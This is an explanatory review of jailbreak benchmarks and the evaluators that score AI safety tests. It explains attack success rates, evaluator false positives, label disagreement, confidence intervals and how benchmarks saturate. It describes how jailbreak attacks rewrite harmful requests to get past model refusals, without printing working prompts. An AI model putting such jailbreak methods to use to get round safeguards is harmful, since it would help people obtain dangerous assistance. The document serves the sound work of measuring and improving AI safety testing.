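# Saturated benchmarks for AI safety evaluators, and what can replace them

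## Jailbreak test sets and the evaluators that score them

Companies that build AI chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that it would normally refuse. To test a model's resistance, researchers keep lists of harmful requests, send them to the model in disguised forms, and count how often it gives harmful help. A single study can produce thousands of answers, more than people can practically read, so a program usually judges them. This program, called a safety evaluator ("evaluator" for short), labels a prompt or a response as harmful or not. Some evaluators are also used in products as guard classifiers, which screen users' prompts and the model's responses.

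Researchers score the evaluators by how well they agree with human labels, and the models by how often they refuse. Both kinds of score are now often near the top of the scale. A score near 100% may mean that the problem is solved or that the test no longer measures it, depending on how the test computes the score.

### From a harmful request to a success rate

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes a jailbreak test as a chain of functions. An attack *J* rewrites a seed request *q*, a plain harmful request such as one for a phishing email, into a new prompt, *p* = *J*(*q*). The target model *M* returns a response, *r* = *M*(*p*). The evaluator then compares *r* with *q*, without access to *p*, and gives a verdict. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as having produced harmful output.

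*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) distinguishes jailbreak prompts that people write, prompts that a second language model drafts and revises, and strings that an optimisation algorithm searches for. The seed requests mostly come from static sets, which are published lists that stay the same for every model and every year. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine incompatible set-ups in earlier papers, then published *HarmBench*, a static set of 510 harmful behaviours with a standard procedure for running it. The earlier set-ups differed, for example, in how long a response the target model generated, which could change the attack success rate by up to 30% with the evaluators then in common use.

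The rule for counting successes matters as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two attacks with reported success rates of 31% and 89%. The first attack got one response per request, while the second got 392 and succeeded if the highest-scoring one passed. If a model gives harmful help once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. So the gap between 31% and 89% may be due more to the number of tries than to the attacks.

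### Two scores, and how the first leaks into the second

The first score that can reach a ceiling is the evaluator's agreement with human labels, which is the share of responses on which the evaluator and people give the same verdict. In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) reported 98.5% agreement for their evaluator on 400 responses they collected and labelled themselves. The practical ceiling may be lower than 100%, because people also disagree with one another. The three experts who labelled responses for Chao and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time.

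The other score is the target model's refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks. *path to astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 likewise reports high rates of harmless responses to single-message harmful requests. Researchers often treat the refusal rate as 100% minus the attack success rate, but the two can differ because a response may neither refuse nor help.

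The refusal rate is usually calculated from an evaluator's verdicts, so the evaluator's mistakes affect it. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A target model faces 1,000 jailbreak attempts and gives harmful help in 20 of them. The evaluator flags 18 of these, along with 49 of the 980 harmless responses, which are false positives. With 67 flags in total, the test reports a jailbreak success rate of 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. Yet the evaluator has labelled 949 of the 1,000 responses correctly, an agreement of about 95%, which looks excellent. A model that never gave harmful help would still show a success rate of 5% on this test.

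Chouldechova and colleagues give the general rule:

measured rate = (true-positive rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Here the true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the evaluator flags (0.90 in the example), and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags (0.05). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that an imperfect evaluator overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the numbers above, the crossover is at a true rate of one third. Strong models have true rates far below that, so near the ceiling most of the error comes from false positives.

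Anyone who knows both error rates can invert the formula to recover the true rate of 2%: (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. But the error rates may change from one target model to the next. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful output half the time and the evaluator is 80% accurate on each, but the split between false positives and false negatives differs, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which evaluators repeatedly mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models.

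Missed harm is harder to correct for. *Catching One in Five* (2026) is about agents that carry out transactions, not jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies. If an evaluator with low sensitivity flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate without human labels. A success rate of 0% may therefore mean that the model is safe or that the evaluator missed the harm. Evaluator errors can also change how attacks rank. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected success rates for the evaluator's precision (the share of items labelled harmful that are harmful), the attack that had looked best in one comparison came out worst.

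### How evaluators reach a verdict

Early jailbreak studies often relied on matching refusal phrases. A program searches the response for stock wording such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can reproduce it. But *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu et al., 2024) reviewed nearly 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that studies used different phrase lists. One well-known list left out "not legal" and "not ethical", so the program could count a refusal in those words as a successful attack.

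A longer list would not fix the deeper problem, which is that a model can fail to refuse without helping. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. Phrase matching scores that response as a successful attack. Still, 14 of the 76 papers in the review used phrase matching, often alongside other evaluators.

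Evaluators designed in 2024 tried to judge the content of the response. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained a classifier by adapting Llama 2 13B, an openly available language model. Given a description of the harmful behaviour and the response, it outputs yes if the model did the harmful thing or clearly tried to, and no otherwise. A malicious script counts even if the code would not run, because they wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence. Guard classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard are also trained, but they check text against a list of hazards and tend to miss any hazard the list omits. The OpenAI moderation service that Wan and colleagues tested has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests.

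A general-purpose language model can judge jailbreaks without special training. The researcher gives it written instructions, the request and the response, and asks for a single verdict on whether the jailbreak worked. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues compared six candidate evaluators with human labels and chose Llama-3-70B, which did about as well as GPT-4 and which anyone could download. The smaller Llama-3 model often refused to give a verdict, which can happen when safety-trained models are asked to read harmful text. The weakness of this method is that one verdict has to cover relevance, detail and correctness at once.

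StrongREJECT, the evaluator that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, breaks that judgement up with a rubric. They had tried to reproduce a translation attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and found that the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. In their rubric a language model first decides whether the response refuses (1) or not (0). It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each on a five-point scale that the program converts to a range from 0 to 1:

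score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal scores zero whatever else it contains. Any other answer scores the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is, so ratings of 0.25 and 0.75 give a score of 0.5, and an answer that is neither specific nor convincing scores zero. Another reason to grade usefulness is that, in experiments by Souly and colleagues, attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so a model that complies may still give a poor answer.

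Chu and colleagues (2025) modelled JADES on the way examiners mark long answers. A language model splits the harmful request into at most five sub-questions, with weights that add up to 1. JADES then divides the response into sentences, discards the irrelevant ones and matches the rest to the sub-questions. It scores each sub-answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and calculates the weighted sum. A total above 0.25 counts as a success. In one example, a response to a request about explosives listed baking ingredients and made vague remarks about assembly. The three sub-questions had weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, and the sub-answers scored 0, 0.25 and 0, so the total was 0.1125 and the attempt counted as a failure. The choice of evaluator can greatly change how strong an attack appears. One attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a 93% success rate under JailbreakBench's evaluator and 69% under JADES.

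Newer designs continue to split the judgement into separate steps. *JailMeter*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, first extracts the parts of a response that bear on the request, then judges only those. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) scores each response for "legitimization" and "enablement", and keeps the rules that turn those scores into a violation in a separate document so that its maintainers can revise the threshold without rewriting the rubric.

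That separation makes sense, because much of the disagreement between evaluators is about where harm begins. The malicious script that would not run is a success by HarmBench's criterion, while JADES would score how far it served the attacker. Wan and colleagues gave eight evaluators the same 1,040 responses from two models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One human annotator's labels gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. Only five of the 76 papers in the review developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

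### What can go wrong with a fixed test

Even a perfect evaluator cannot make an outdated jailbreak prompt a useful test. Chao and colleagues ran a popular hand-written jailbreak template on 100 harmful requests. It worked on 90% of them against Vicuna, an open model, and on none against Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Those zeros did not show that the three models resisted jailbreaks in general, because a different attack on the same requests succeeded 90% of the time against Llama-2, 93% against GPT-3.5 and 78% against GPT-4. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so well known.

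Four terms help to separate the ways in which a high score can mislead.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data. A contaminated system may score well by recalling the answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new item.

Test-set reuse means scoring many successive systems on the same items. This is normal practice with a static set, but it becomes a risk when people use earlier scores to decide what to build or submit next.

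Developers who reuse a test set can raise their scores by reacting to earlier results on it. Adaptive overfitting is the part of the gain that comes from doing this and disappears on fresh data from the same source. To guard against it, Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for tuning and forbade tuning on the other 410. For the same reason, Chao and colleagues barred entrants from using the benchmark's own evaluator to develop attacks or defences.

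Distribution shift occurs when the data a system is later used on differs in kind from the data used to validate it. *JAILJUDGE* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests how evaluators handle this shift, using more than 4,500 responses of the same kinds as its training data and more than 6,000 from a multilingual set held out of training.

If a team scores its evaluator on 500 labelled English responses and some of them were also in the training data, the test is contaminated. If the team runs forty versions of the evaluator on the same 500 responses, that is test-set reuse. Suppose none of the versions trained on the test items, and version 40 beats version 1 by six points on the 500 but by only one point on a large new batch from the same source. The other five points are adaptive overfitting, give or take sampling error. If the team then puts version 40 into a product whose users write in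 Swahili and its error rate rises, the cause is distribution shift. The new batch could have exposed contamination or overfitting, but not the errors in Swahili, because it was also in English.

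## What the arithmetic of a near-perfect score allows

A score of 97% can mislead even if no test item has leaked into an evaluator's training data and nobody has tuned the evaluator to the test. The reasons take only simple arithmetic to work out. The test may be small, or its labels may be wrong. Harm may be much rarer in use than on the test, and the test may leave out the kind of item that causes trouble.

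### What 300 items can show

An evaluator agrees with the human labels on 291 of 300 responses, or 97%. Another 300 responses from the same source would give a slightly different score, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy, the share that the evaluator would get right over an unlimited supply of such responses. The usual formula, for *n* items, is:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ *n*)

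This gives 95.1% to 98.9%. But the formula estimates the uncertainty from the score itself, so the interval shrinks as the score nears 100% and has zero width at 100%, even on a test with only 20 items.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of from the observed score. It includes every accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors. For 291 correct out of 300, the interval is 94.4% to 98.4%, which extends further below the observed 97% than above it. For a perfect score on *n* items, the lower end simplifies to *n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84). *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark for formatting errors in model-generated text, gives the example of 180 correct out of 180. The usual interval for that score is 100% to 100%, while Wilson's is 97.9% to 100%.

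An evaluator that errs on average once in a hundred responses has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of getting 300 in a row right. So zero errors in 300 responses is still consistent with an error rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* responses with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing an error rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 responses without a mistake.

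Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even on smaller sets. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson's method for yes/no scores on small samples.

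Comparisons between evaluators have the same limit. Suppose a rival gets 294 of the same 300 responses right. If the two evaluators err on different responses, only one of them is right on 15 responses, the rival on nine and the first evaluator on six. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 61% of the time. If the rival's six mistakes are all among the first evaluator's nine, the two differ on only three responses, all in the rival's favor, and three tosses all land the same way 25% of the time. Neither result is good evidence that the rival is better. A test is saturated when the best systems score near the ceiling and the differences between their scores are not statistically significant.

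A benchmark can also provide less evidence than its number of items suggests. These formulas assume that items are independent, but a jailbreak set may contain the same seed request under ten different attacks, and an evaluator that misjudges one response to a request is more likely to misjudge the others. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar case, with several exam questions about one passage of text, and found that the usual intervals were again too narrow. A standard approximation divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten responses per request and a correlation of 0.3, 300 responses provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the interval around 97% widens to roughly 91% to 99%.

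Recall, also called the true-positive rate, depends only on the harmful responses. If 20 of the 300 responses are harmful and the evaluator catches them all, the Wilson interval for its recall still has a lower bound of 84%.

### When people disagree about the labels

If 12 of the 300 human labels are wrong, a faultless evaluator scores 288, or 96%. The evaluator that scored 291 disagrees with only nine labels, so it must have reproduced at least three of the wrong ones. This can happen by chance, or because the evaluator trained on data from the same labellers and learned their habits.

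*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label 41,944 prompt–response pairs collected from seven open models. Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of these, while Gemini agreed with the first person on 95.4% and with the second on 92.6%. If the first person's labels were the answer key, Gemini would score almost three points higher than the second person.

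Gemini's agreement was higher because the two people had different thresholds for "harmful", and Gemini's was close to the first person's. The first person marked 161 pairs as harmful, Gemini 163 and the second person only 103. Together with the agreement figure, these counts imply that the first person said "harmful" in 68 of the two people's 78 disagreements. Gemini's higher agreement does not show that the first person's threshold was better.

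Raw agreement also looks high whenever most items are harmless, because two people who rarely flag anything will mostly agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the two people here, chance agreement is about 78%, so their 92.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.66. Kappa is lower still where harm is contested. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, annotators disputed 27% of 525 responses and their mean kappa was 0.31. They agreed least about pity and erasure, and most about physical harm and stereotyping. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on prompts that a strong guard classifier had misclassified. If an evaluator scored 98% on items with this much disagreement, the score would need an explanation.

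Agreement above the human level can be legitimate. If three people label each response and each errs independently 5% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only 0.7% of the time. A good evaluator could match 99% of those verdicts, while a fourth person would match about 94%. But voting only removes independent errors, so any bias that most of the labellers share remains.

Rechecking every item in a benchmark is expensive, so label-error audits often use a program to pick out the suspicious ones. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an algorithm chose the candidates and people checked them. Their corrections made it possible to compare each system's accuracy on the original and corrected labels. The error count is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels the algorithm passed over.

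In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used language models for this first pass when relabelling 32,460 items from nine safety datasets. Three models from different companies labelled every item, and people settled the 12,327 (38%) on which the models disagreed about the harm or its category. The remaining items kept the label the models agreed on, so any mistake that all three shared is still in the answer key.

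An audit can also favour the system under test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the developers of this guard classifier reviewed its remaining failures and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it had apparently missed were mislabelled. They may be right, but a review that covers only failures can raise the score and cannot lower it. If a classifier disagrees with 30 of 1,000 labels and reviewers decide that 20 of those labels were wrong, its score rises from 97% to 99%. If another 20 labels are wrong among the 970 on which it agreed, correcting them would bring the score back to 97%. Auditors can avoid this bias by checking labels without regard to the tested systems' answers. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrected two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic, annotators worked without seeing the tested models' outputs.

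Cleaning a benchmark can also show that not all of the remaining errors come from bad labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of fifteen benchmarks regarded as saturated, aiming to make a score of 100% attainable. Models still made real mistakes on them, although people had tended to blame the last few errors on the labels. Safety sets are harder to clean this way, because dropping every response on which people disagree would also remove the borderline cases, where an evaluator's judgement matters most.

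### Rare harm and false positives

Many test sets are roughly half harmful and half harmless. On a balanced set of 1,000 responses, an evaluator with 95% recall that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses makes 475 correct flags and 25 false ones, so its precision is 95%. If only 2% of the 1,000 responses are harmful, the same evaluator makes 19 correct flags and 49 false ones. Its precision falls to 28%, and the harm rate estimated from its flags is 6.8%.

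| Responses that are harmful | Evaluator's accuracy | Responses it flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 95% | 14% | 68% |
| 2% | 95% | 6.8% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 5.5% | 9% |

To keep 95% precision when 2% of responses are harmful, the evaluator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, showing that would take about 3,000 harmless responses without one false flag.

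Harm was nearly this rare in the responses that Mishra and colleagues collected, at 3.66%. Measured against Gemini's labels, the open guard classifier WildGuard caught 73.5% of the harmful responses in their test split, but half of its flags were wrong. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of 2.7% and an accuracy of about 96.5%, compared with 96.4% for a program that never flags anything. Llama Guard 3 did worse, with a precision of 17%. Low precision was due partly to the rarity of harm and partly to both classifiers having learned definitions of harm somewhat different from the one behind the labels. Llama Guard's precision rose to 75% after training on the new labels.

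An overall accuracy figure can hide low precision on the items that matter most. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses to check their automated judge. Its accuracy was 88%, slightly below the 90% they had predicted. On responses to one set of adversarial prompts, however, its precision was 58%, so about two in five of its flags were false, though it missed little real harm. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) also found false positives when auditing a judge of attacks against AI agents. In every verdict that reviewers overturned, the judge had reported a success that had not happened. The paper cautions that finding no missed attacks in a sample does not mean there are none, which follows from the sample-size arithmetic.

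Drawing many responses to each request and counting the request as a success if any response is flagged also makes false positives more likely. Suppose the target model never gives harmful help, the evaluator wrongly flags 5% of responses, and its errors are independent. With 100 responses per request, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance is still 63%. To keep it to 5%, the evaluator could wrongly flag only about one response in 2,000.

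Real errors are not fully independent. If the evaluator always misjudged responses to the same 5% of requests and no others, only 5% of requests would count as successes, however many responses the test drew. The true figure lies between this and the figure for independent errors, and a researcher can find it by running the evaluator on many responses that people have confirmed to be harmless. Because its human audit found inflated attack success rates, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps if the model sometimes complies, but the evaluator in this example would still flag about 5% of responses from a model that never does, so someone has to read the flagged responses.

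### Correcting a measured rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

This is the formula for the measured rate, solved for the true rate, and it turns the evaluator's 6.8% back into 2%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the formula works only if the denominator, recall minus the false-positive rate, is not zero. It is zero when an evaluator flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its flags don't help tell them apart. A small denominator is nearly as bad, because it magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square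 of the denominator, so halving the denominator doubles the margin of error.

Even a strong evaluator gives an imprecise estimate when harm is rare. Suppose the 5% false-positive rate comes from 300 harmless responses, of which the evaluator flagged 15. The Wilson interval for that rate is 3.1% to 8.1%. Putting 3.1% into the formula gives a true rate of 4%, and putting in 8.1% gives a negative number. The data are therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to twice the estimate.

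When the true rate is near the ceiling, it may be better to skip the evaluator and have people label a random sample of the target model's responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a condition for when the corrected estimate has lower variance than this direct count, given the same number of human labels. For an evaluator with 95% recall and 5% false positives, the condition holds only for true rates between about 6% and 94%.

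The correction fails most badly when the error rates come from different data. It still works when harm becomes more or less common, so researchers can measure error rates on a balanced set and apply them where harm is rare. But the error rates themselves must stay the same. Suppose researchers measure a false positive rate of 1% on plain refusals, while the true rate on responses to jailbreaks is 5%. The formula then corrects the observed 6.8% to 6.2%, which is three times the real amount of harm.

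Fiedler found a worse case when comparing two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one automated judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the resulting gap. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval, which then ran from −64 to +53 points.

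Prediction-powered inference did better in that comparison. This method starts from human labels on each model's own responses and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the estimate, relying on them less when the judge is poor. It put Gemma ahead, although by 15 points instead of 5. It can be biased if the labelled sample has a larger or smaller share of harmful responses than the test. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the evaluator separately for each target model and, where appropriate, each jailbreak method. This requires more labels, but it is the only way to find out whether error rates measured on one model or method apply to another.

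### Kinds of item that the set leaves out

A confidence interval on a test score applies only to the kinds of items in the test. Suppose an evaluator is right on 97% of responses of those kinds, but a tenth of the responses it judges in use are of a kind the test left out. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 87.3% to 97.3%, depending on how often it is right on the untested kind, and adding more test items of the kinds already included would not narrow that range.

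*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) tested evaluators on 50 responses, all of them harmful, and several, including WildGuard, scored 100%. A program that flagged everything would have scored the same, because the set had no harmless responses to flag by mistake. On a sample from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, WildGuard's accuracy was 66%.

The choice of target model can also leave gaps in a test set. Mishra and colleagues sent 6,000 prompts to seven models. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18, and exactly one did so for 159. A test set with responses from a single model will lack many of the failures that an evaluator would meet in other models. Existing sets also have gaps in subject matter. Mo and colleagues combined nine datasets because each covered only some kinds of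 risk, and the classifiers they trained did worse on sources held out of training.

Some test sets contain items that don't belong. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that a jailbreak study had listed as requests for prohibited political activity. One asked for something that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is weak evidence of danger because so few of the requests were clearly harmful.

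### When a high score does mean mastery

A large, clean and representative test can justify a strong claim. Suppose an evaluator correctly classifies 2,990 of 3,000 harmful responses and 2,995 of 3,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who could not see its verdicts have checked the labels, and both groups are fresh random samples of the responses it will judge in use. The Wilson intervals put its recall at 99.4% or higher and its false-positive rate at 0.4% or lower. If 2% of responses are harmful, it would flag at most about 2.4% of all responses. For most purposes that evaluator has mastered the task, though up to a sixth of its flags could still be false.

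An evaluator may also have mastered a task despite a lower score on a noisier test. If 2% of the labels are wrong at random, independently of the evaluator's mistakes, an observed score of 97% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 99%. The task can also be narrow. An evaluator that reliably recognises plain refusals in English has mastered something useful, even if nobody yet knows how it handles half-compliant answers in Swahili.

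## How often benchmarks saturate, from leaderboards and developers' reports

A leaderboard shows when the top models' scores have bunched together, but not whether those models have mastered the task or the test has just become too easy for them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined the top scores on 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 of them as having high or very high saturation. Most of the 60 test knowledge, reasoning or coding. The evidence for jailbreak and refusal benchmarks is patchier. It comes from a Stanford database that marks several of them as saturated, and from system cards, the documents in which AI companies report test results for their own models.

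### Measuring saturation on a leaderboard

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated, as above, when the top scores are statistically alike and near the ceiling, the highest score that models seem able to reach. If the scores are alike but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a case where this happened. The definition does not depend on human performance, since models can all do better than people and still differ from one another.

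To put a number on saturation, the study takes the best score on a leaderboard, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, and compares the gap between them with its standard error:

standard error = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) ÷ *N*)

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ standard error

index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. In the study, saturation counts as very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high above 0.9.

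Akhtar and colleagues set *N* to √*n*, where *n* is the number of items, instead of the more natural choice of *n* itself. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using *n* would give the largest ones tiny standard errors and therefore very low indices.

This choice can change the index from "high" to "low". Suppose the best model scores 99% on 400 items and the fifth-best scores 97%, a difference of eight items. With *N* = √400 = 20, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, the gap is 0.45 standard errors and the index is about 0.81, or "high". With *N* = 400, the standard error is 1 point, the gap is 2.03 standard errors and the index is about 0.02, or "low".

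Both calculations use the same models and the same test. The square root is a compromise and doesn't estimate how much information 400 items provide. Even 40 questions repeated ten times each would be worth 40 independent items, while the square root of 400 is only 20.

Counting every item would not fix the index, though, because the first and fifth scores are the extremes of a ranked list. If five models were equally good and had independent errors, their highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average, by chance. With *N* = *n*, that gives an index of about 0.07, which would put the benchmark in the "low" category even though the models do not differ in ability.

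Akhtar and colleagues published five worked examples. The last column below applies their formula with *n* in place of √*n*.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
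| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

The study also gives a conventional test, which treats scores as statistically alike if they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. If *N* is the square root of the number of items, the scores on all five benchmarks are alike by this test, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap is 11.4 points on 2,500 items. If *N* is the full number of items, that gap is almost nine standard errors. So the index is not a significance test, and its category labels depend heavily on the choice of *N*.

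It ranks benchmarks more consistently than it categorises them. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √*n* to *n*, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept their category. Comparing the first score with the third instead of the fifth left 48% in the same category. They note that most moves were to a neighbouring category, although MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each drop three categories in the table above.

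The formula also leaves out the second half of the definition, the distance to the ceiling. The study uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which automatically puts the top model there. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, yet its top models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. At least one of the 29 benchmarks is therefore not saturated by their own definition. The count supports the weaker claim that on nearly half of the benchmarks, the top five scores were close together relative to a generous margin of error.

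### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text benchmarks that had clear rules and usable leaderboards and appeared in at least five reports, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and origin to test common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last.

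Age and size were the most consistent predictors when a single regression included all these properties. The effect of size is partly built into the index. If the 400-item test above had 4,000 items and the scores stayed at 99% and 97%, the index would fall from 0.81 to 0.52. This drop is valid, since a larger test can detect smaller differences, but it comes from sampling and would occur with any set of models.

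Age affects saturation less than the summary suggests. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. This simple trend is not statistically significant.

Even if the trend is real, its cause is uncertain. Developers may have tuned their models to old benchmarks, or the items may have leaked into training data. Old benchmarks may also be easy because people wrote them to challenge weaker models. Akhtar and colleagues favour the idea that repeated optimisation against a fixed target pushes scores closer together, but acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause from their data. One of their results fits this idea poorly. If optimisation were responsible, heavily used benchmarks should be more saturated than neglected ones of the same age, but after controlling for age, they found no significant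 association between saturation and either citations or appearances in developers' reports. This result isn't decisive, because the selection rules had already removed most of the neglected benchmarks.

The study detected no benefit from private test data, open-ended answers or varied question templates. The strength of this evidence depends on how many benchmarks were in each group.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the same 48% rate as the whole sample, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. So even if none had been saturated, the result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless use their data to reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, and the slides list the protection from private test sets as a myth. Four cases are too few to support either claim,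 and private test sets remain a reasonable design to consider.

The comparison of answer formats is better balanced, with 28 closed-ended benchmarks, such as multiple choice, and 31 open-ended ones, but the saturation rates would still have to differ by about 25 percentage points to be significantly different. The comparison of templates had groups of 14 and 46 benchmarks, and the difference had a *p*-value of 0.10, which is inconclusive. Benchmarks in several languages looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average.

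Expert-written benchmarks were the main exception. They were less saturated than others of comparable age, although the groups differed too much in age for a clean comparison. Of the 60 benchmarks in the sample, 40 had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or contamination. These 40 were more saturated than the other 20, but also older.

These findings don't transfer easily to jailbreak tests, partly because only one of the 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench, is a set of harmful requests. By comparison, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Another reason is that a mathematics benchmark is most useful when models get many of its problems wrong, whereas a developer wants its model to refuse every plainly harmful request, and good training should raise that score to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues allow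 for this by calling saturation neutral, and a problem only if it does not reflect mastery.

### Jailbreak and refusal sets that Stanford marks as saturated

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* collects item-by-item results from 270 benchmarks and marks many of them as saturated or not saturated. It marks Chao and colleagues' JailbreakBench as saturated. That entry covers 2,001 items and ten systems, with responses to five jailbreak methods. It gives no threshold for saturation, and results from only ten systems are weak evidence about the many models released since. The same set could include both a hand-written template that no longer works on any current model and an attack that still works on most of them.

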